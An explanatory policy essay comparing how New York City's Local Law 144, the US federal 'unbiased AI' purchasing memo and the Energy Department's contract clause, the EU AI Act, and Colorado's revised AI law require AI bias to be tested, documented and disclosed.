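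Some audits provide no information specific to the employer that posted them. The law lets employers pool data with other users of the same tool, and several companies' audits of software from the vendor HireVue had so many identical figures that they probably came from the same analysis. Auditors can also use invented test data when there are too few real applicants. About 16% of the reports used such data, and in some cases the auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random number function. A tool tested this way would almost always look fair, because random scores do not depend on an applicant's race.

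Audits are also difficult to compare over time, because employers often replaced an old audit with the new one at the same web address. Gerchick and colleagues could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. They recommend a public register that holds all audits in a standard format and preserves old versions. The register would spare researchers most of their searching, but it would not show which employers had wrongly decided that they needed no audit.

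### Two complaints

The city is responsible for finding those employers. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its system "ineffective" in a report published on December 2, 2025. The department had received only two complaints about automated hiring tools, according to Hoodline (2026).

The department recorded only two complaints in two years, partly because complaints got lost. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 helpline, 75% never reached the department. In *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, Timko and Schmidt report that the helpline told one caller to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law. But even if the same share of real complaints was lost, two recorded complaints would imply only about eight attempts.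 A likelier reason for the low number is that rejected applicants seldom know software was involved, let alone how much weight it had.

The city's checks were also poor. The department reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving issues such as the auditor's independence, the data and how the company had posted its results. DLA Piper adds that the department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. The review did not cover employers that had posted nothing.

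The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, promising to handle complaints better and review employers more closely. However, Timko and Schmidt report that it refused to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without them. Those refusals matter more than the promises, because a system that waits for complaints will miss most employers whose violations applicants cannot see. Timko and Schmidt's firm, DCI Consulting, sells bias audits and would gain from stricter enforcement, but they describe the reply in terms quite favourable to the city.

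The department has since become more aggressive. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), published on November 17, describes a larger budget, more staff, a new analytics division and a commissioner, Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the FTC. The law firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools before the department contacts them. After the Comptroller's report, a council member proposed an AI oversight office inside the department, with an online complaint portal. The portal would help applicants who suspect a violation, but only inspections of employers' actual hiring procedures could show whether a missing audit is lawful.

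### The US government as a buyer

In July 2025, President Trump signed an order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", that requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". The White House budget office issued memo M-26-04 on December 11, 2025, to implement the order.

Under the first principle, truth-seeking, a model should answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy, science and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty. Under the second, ideological neutrality, it should be a nonpartisan tool. Developers must not intentionally build in partisan or ideological judgements unless the user asks for them or they are "readily accessible to the end user", as quoted by Federal News Network. The second exception seems to allow a slant that the developer has openly disclosed. The principles mainly concern political slant,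 so a model could satisfy both and still work badly for speakers of some languages.

Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025) sets out what agencies must request from a vendor and what they may request in addition:

| Agencies must request | Agencies may also request |
|---|---|
| An acceptable use policy | What the developer did before and after training that affects accuracy, such as filters, rules for answering and tests for biased output |
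| A model card, system card or data card | The methods and results of bias evaluations |
| Guides or tutorials for users | Tools for governing the model and citing its sources |
| A way for users to report outputs that violate the principles | Changes that a reseller or other third party made to the model |

The largest developers already publish most of the required documents, so the requirement adds little for them. The optional documents could reveal much more, especially the methods behind bias scores. Under the memo, agencies should avoid demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights. The memo exempts national security systems, models obtained under free open-source licences, and AI that contractors use incidentally for administration. Agencies had until March 11, 2026, to change their purchasing rules, and the memo expires in December 2027.

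### How the Department of Energy applied the memo

The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), issued on May 8, turned the memo into a contract clause. The memo forbids developers to encode ideological judgements intentionally. The clause is stricter in one respect, because it bars a model from systematically favouring any party, ideology or viewpoint by default, whatever its developer intended. Compliance therefore depends on the model's behaviour, which should be much easier to prove than the developer's intention.

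Under the clause, a contractor must:

- test for ideological, demographic and viewpoint bias, where feasible with paired prompts that differ only in the side they take, and summarise the results on request;
- fix any material bias that the government identifies, at no extra charge;
- give advance written notice of material changes to the model, its safety policies or its content filters;
- describe, on request, the system prompts and safety policies that materially affect the model's behaviour, and the testing done before deployment;
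- check every year that the system still complies.

If the contractor does not correct a violation, the department can withhold payment or end the contract. This list requires more than developers usually publish about mitigation. An official could learn from it which system prompt makes a model even-handed and what the developer expects to happen when that prompt changes.

The clause has a large gap, though. Until it issues further guidance, the department is excluding its management and operating contracts, which it uses to run most of its national laboratories. Existing contracts are another gap across the government. Under the memo, agencies are to amend them only "to the extent practicable", and the department's deadline for amending a contract is that contract's next extension.

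Agencies had already signed up for the leading models. Federal News Network reported in December 2025 that 43 agencies had joined cheap government-wide deals, some for $1 or less. *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (Hickok, 2026) notes that xAI's contract, signed in September 2025, runs for 18 months. Unless it is amended earlier, it could stay on the old terms until about March 2027.

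### Better disclosure or a political line

Supporters see the memo as an ordinary improvement in purchasing. José Arrieta, a former chief information officer at the US health department who now runs a technology company, told Federal News Network that the memo does not ban any model and gives officials backing to ask vendors harder questions. His point is fair as far as documents are concerned, because an official who previously had no right to see a bias evaluation can now make access to it a condition of the sale.

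Hickok, whose Center for AI and Digital Policy campaigns for stronger safeguards, calls the memo a good starting point but considers it too weak. The memo sets no minimum level of detail for a model card, so a vendor could comply by handing over a vague card with a few benchmark scores. Vendors evaluate themselves, although an earlier memo on buying AI called for independent evaluation. Users' reports usually go to the vendor, which has an interest in playing them down. The public sees almost none of this information.

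Another objection is that the government will use the memo to push models towards its own politics. The order behind it names "diversity, equity, and inclusion" as an example of the ideology to keep out, so it starts from one side's view of what bias is. The agency buying a model also judges whether it is neutral, which gives a developer that fears losing payment a reason to train its model towards answers officials will like. Most developers sell the same underlying model to everyone, so other users could receive those answers too. The memo also lets agencies ask which changes a developer made to comply with other governments' regulations, so work done to prevent discrimination under European law might count against a model when a US agency evaluates it.

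The Energy Department's clause offers some protection against this because it requires tests for demographic bias as well as political slant, and forbids favouring any party, including the president's. Uneven enforcement is the greater danger. Hickok's organisation and others warned the budget office that xAI's Grok had produced conspiracy theories and Holocaust-denial talking points, yet by March 2026 the administration was still expanding its use of the model. The reason could be slow handling of existing contracts rather than favouritism, but agencies publish too little about their decisions for outsiders to tell. The evidence so far does not show that the memo has changed any model's politics, but the memo does give developers another reason to measure political slant and, as one interviewee suggested about bias more generally, to keep quiet about other work on fairness.

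Publishing the test questions, the results and any demand for a correction would help answer both objections. Critics could then check whether an agency held left-leaning and right-leaning models to the same standard.

### European duties to look for bias

The EU's AI Act addresses bias earlier, in the data used to develop and test a system. It classifies AI for recruiting, promoting and dismissing workers as high-risk. Under Article 10, the developer of a high-risk system must examine its training, validation and test data for biases that could harm health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and must take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them. The Act also allows developers to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when strictly necessary to find and correct bias, whereas New York's auditors must rely on the data applicants choose to disclose.

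Annex IV requires the technical documentation for such a system to describe where the data came from, how the developer selected and cleaned them, the metrics used to test for potentially discriminatory effects, and the system's accuracy for particular groups. The documentation must also include dated and signed test reports, the main design choices and the reasons for them, and any trade-offs the developer made to meet the Act's requirements. For example, a developer that accepted lower accuracy to narrow a gap between men and women would have to record that decision. None of the model cards that Puhlfürß and colleagues examined documented such a trade-off.

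Few people will read the documentation, which the developer keeps for ten years and gives to the authorities when they ask. Employers that use the system receive instructions, with information about its performance for particular groups where appropriate. The public can see an entry in an EU database that describes the system and its purpose but contains no bias results. For hiring tools, the developer normally checks its own compliance, without an outside auditor.

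These duties were to apply from August 2, 2026. In May, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them until December 2, 2027, for uses such as hiring, and until August 2, 2028, for AI built into products that already have safety rules. Job applicants in Europe will therefore wait at least another year for protection under the 2024 Act.

The duties for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have applied to new models since August 2025. Annex XI requires developers to document, where applicable, their methods for detecting identifiable biases in their data. This duty is narrow, since a developer could describe how it counted male and female doctors in its training text without testing whether the finished model writes about them differently. The AI Office and national authorities can request this documentation, but the Act does not require developers to publish it. Developers must publish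 a summary of their training content, which describes the kinds of sources used but not how the developer checked them for bias. Free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation duty unless they pose systemic risk.

### What Colorado dropped

Colorado's 2024 AI Act came closest to a general American duty to document bias mitigation. It would have required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters. Developers would have had to tell customers how they had tested a system for discrimination and what they had done to reduce it, and to publish a statement about how they managed the risk. Businesses using the system would have had to do regular impact assessments.

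None of this took effect. Lawmakers first delayed the act and then, in May 2026, replaced it with a narrower law that applies from January 1, 2027. Developers must still tell customers what a system is for, what categories of data it was trained on and what its known limitations are. People must be told when an automated system is involved in an important decision, and anyone who gets an unfavourable decision can ask for an explanation, correct wrong data and request human review.

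The replacement drops the special duty of care, the impact assessments, the public statement and the developer's account of how it tested for and reduced discrimination. Ordinary discrimination law still applies, so a biased decision can be just as illegal as before. But a rejected applicant who suspects discrimination will have an explanation of only one decision. A pattern of bias usually becomes visible only across hundreds of decisions, and the impact assessments would have been the natural place to look for one.

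### Results, methods and choices

The five sets of duties differ in what they ask for and in who may read the answer:

| Rule | Bias result | Test method | Mitigation choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Public | Partly public, often unclear | Not required |
| US memo M-26-04 | To the agency, on request | To the agency, on request | Partly, to the agency, on request |
| EU, high-risk systems (from December 2027 for hiring) | To authorities, and partly to the employer | To authorities | To authorities, including trade-offs |
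| EU, general-purpose models | Not specifically required | Methods for finding bias in data, to authorities | Only within a general account of design choices |
| Colorado's replacement law | Not specifically required | Not specifically required | Not specifically required |

Only New York requires a bias result to be published, and none of the five requires a developer to publish which bias mitigation it chose. Suppose a hiring tool's ratio for women rises from 0.67 to 0.85 between two annual audits. The vendor may have retrained the tool, the employer may have lowered its cut-off, or more women may have declined to state their sex. Applicants in New York would see the higher ratio but could not tell why it rose. A European regulator could find the reason in the technical file, but applicants in Europe would not see even the ratio.

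New York could close much of this gap by requiring employers to add a few lines to each audit explaining what had changed since the last one and why. That would expose employers to more lawsuits, so some would decide that the law did not cover them. The requirement would therefore work only with inspections, or with some legal protection for employers that publish an unfavourable result and correct it.
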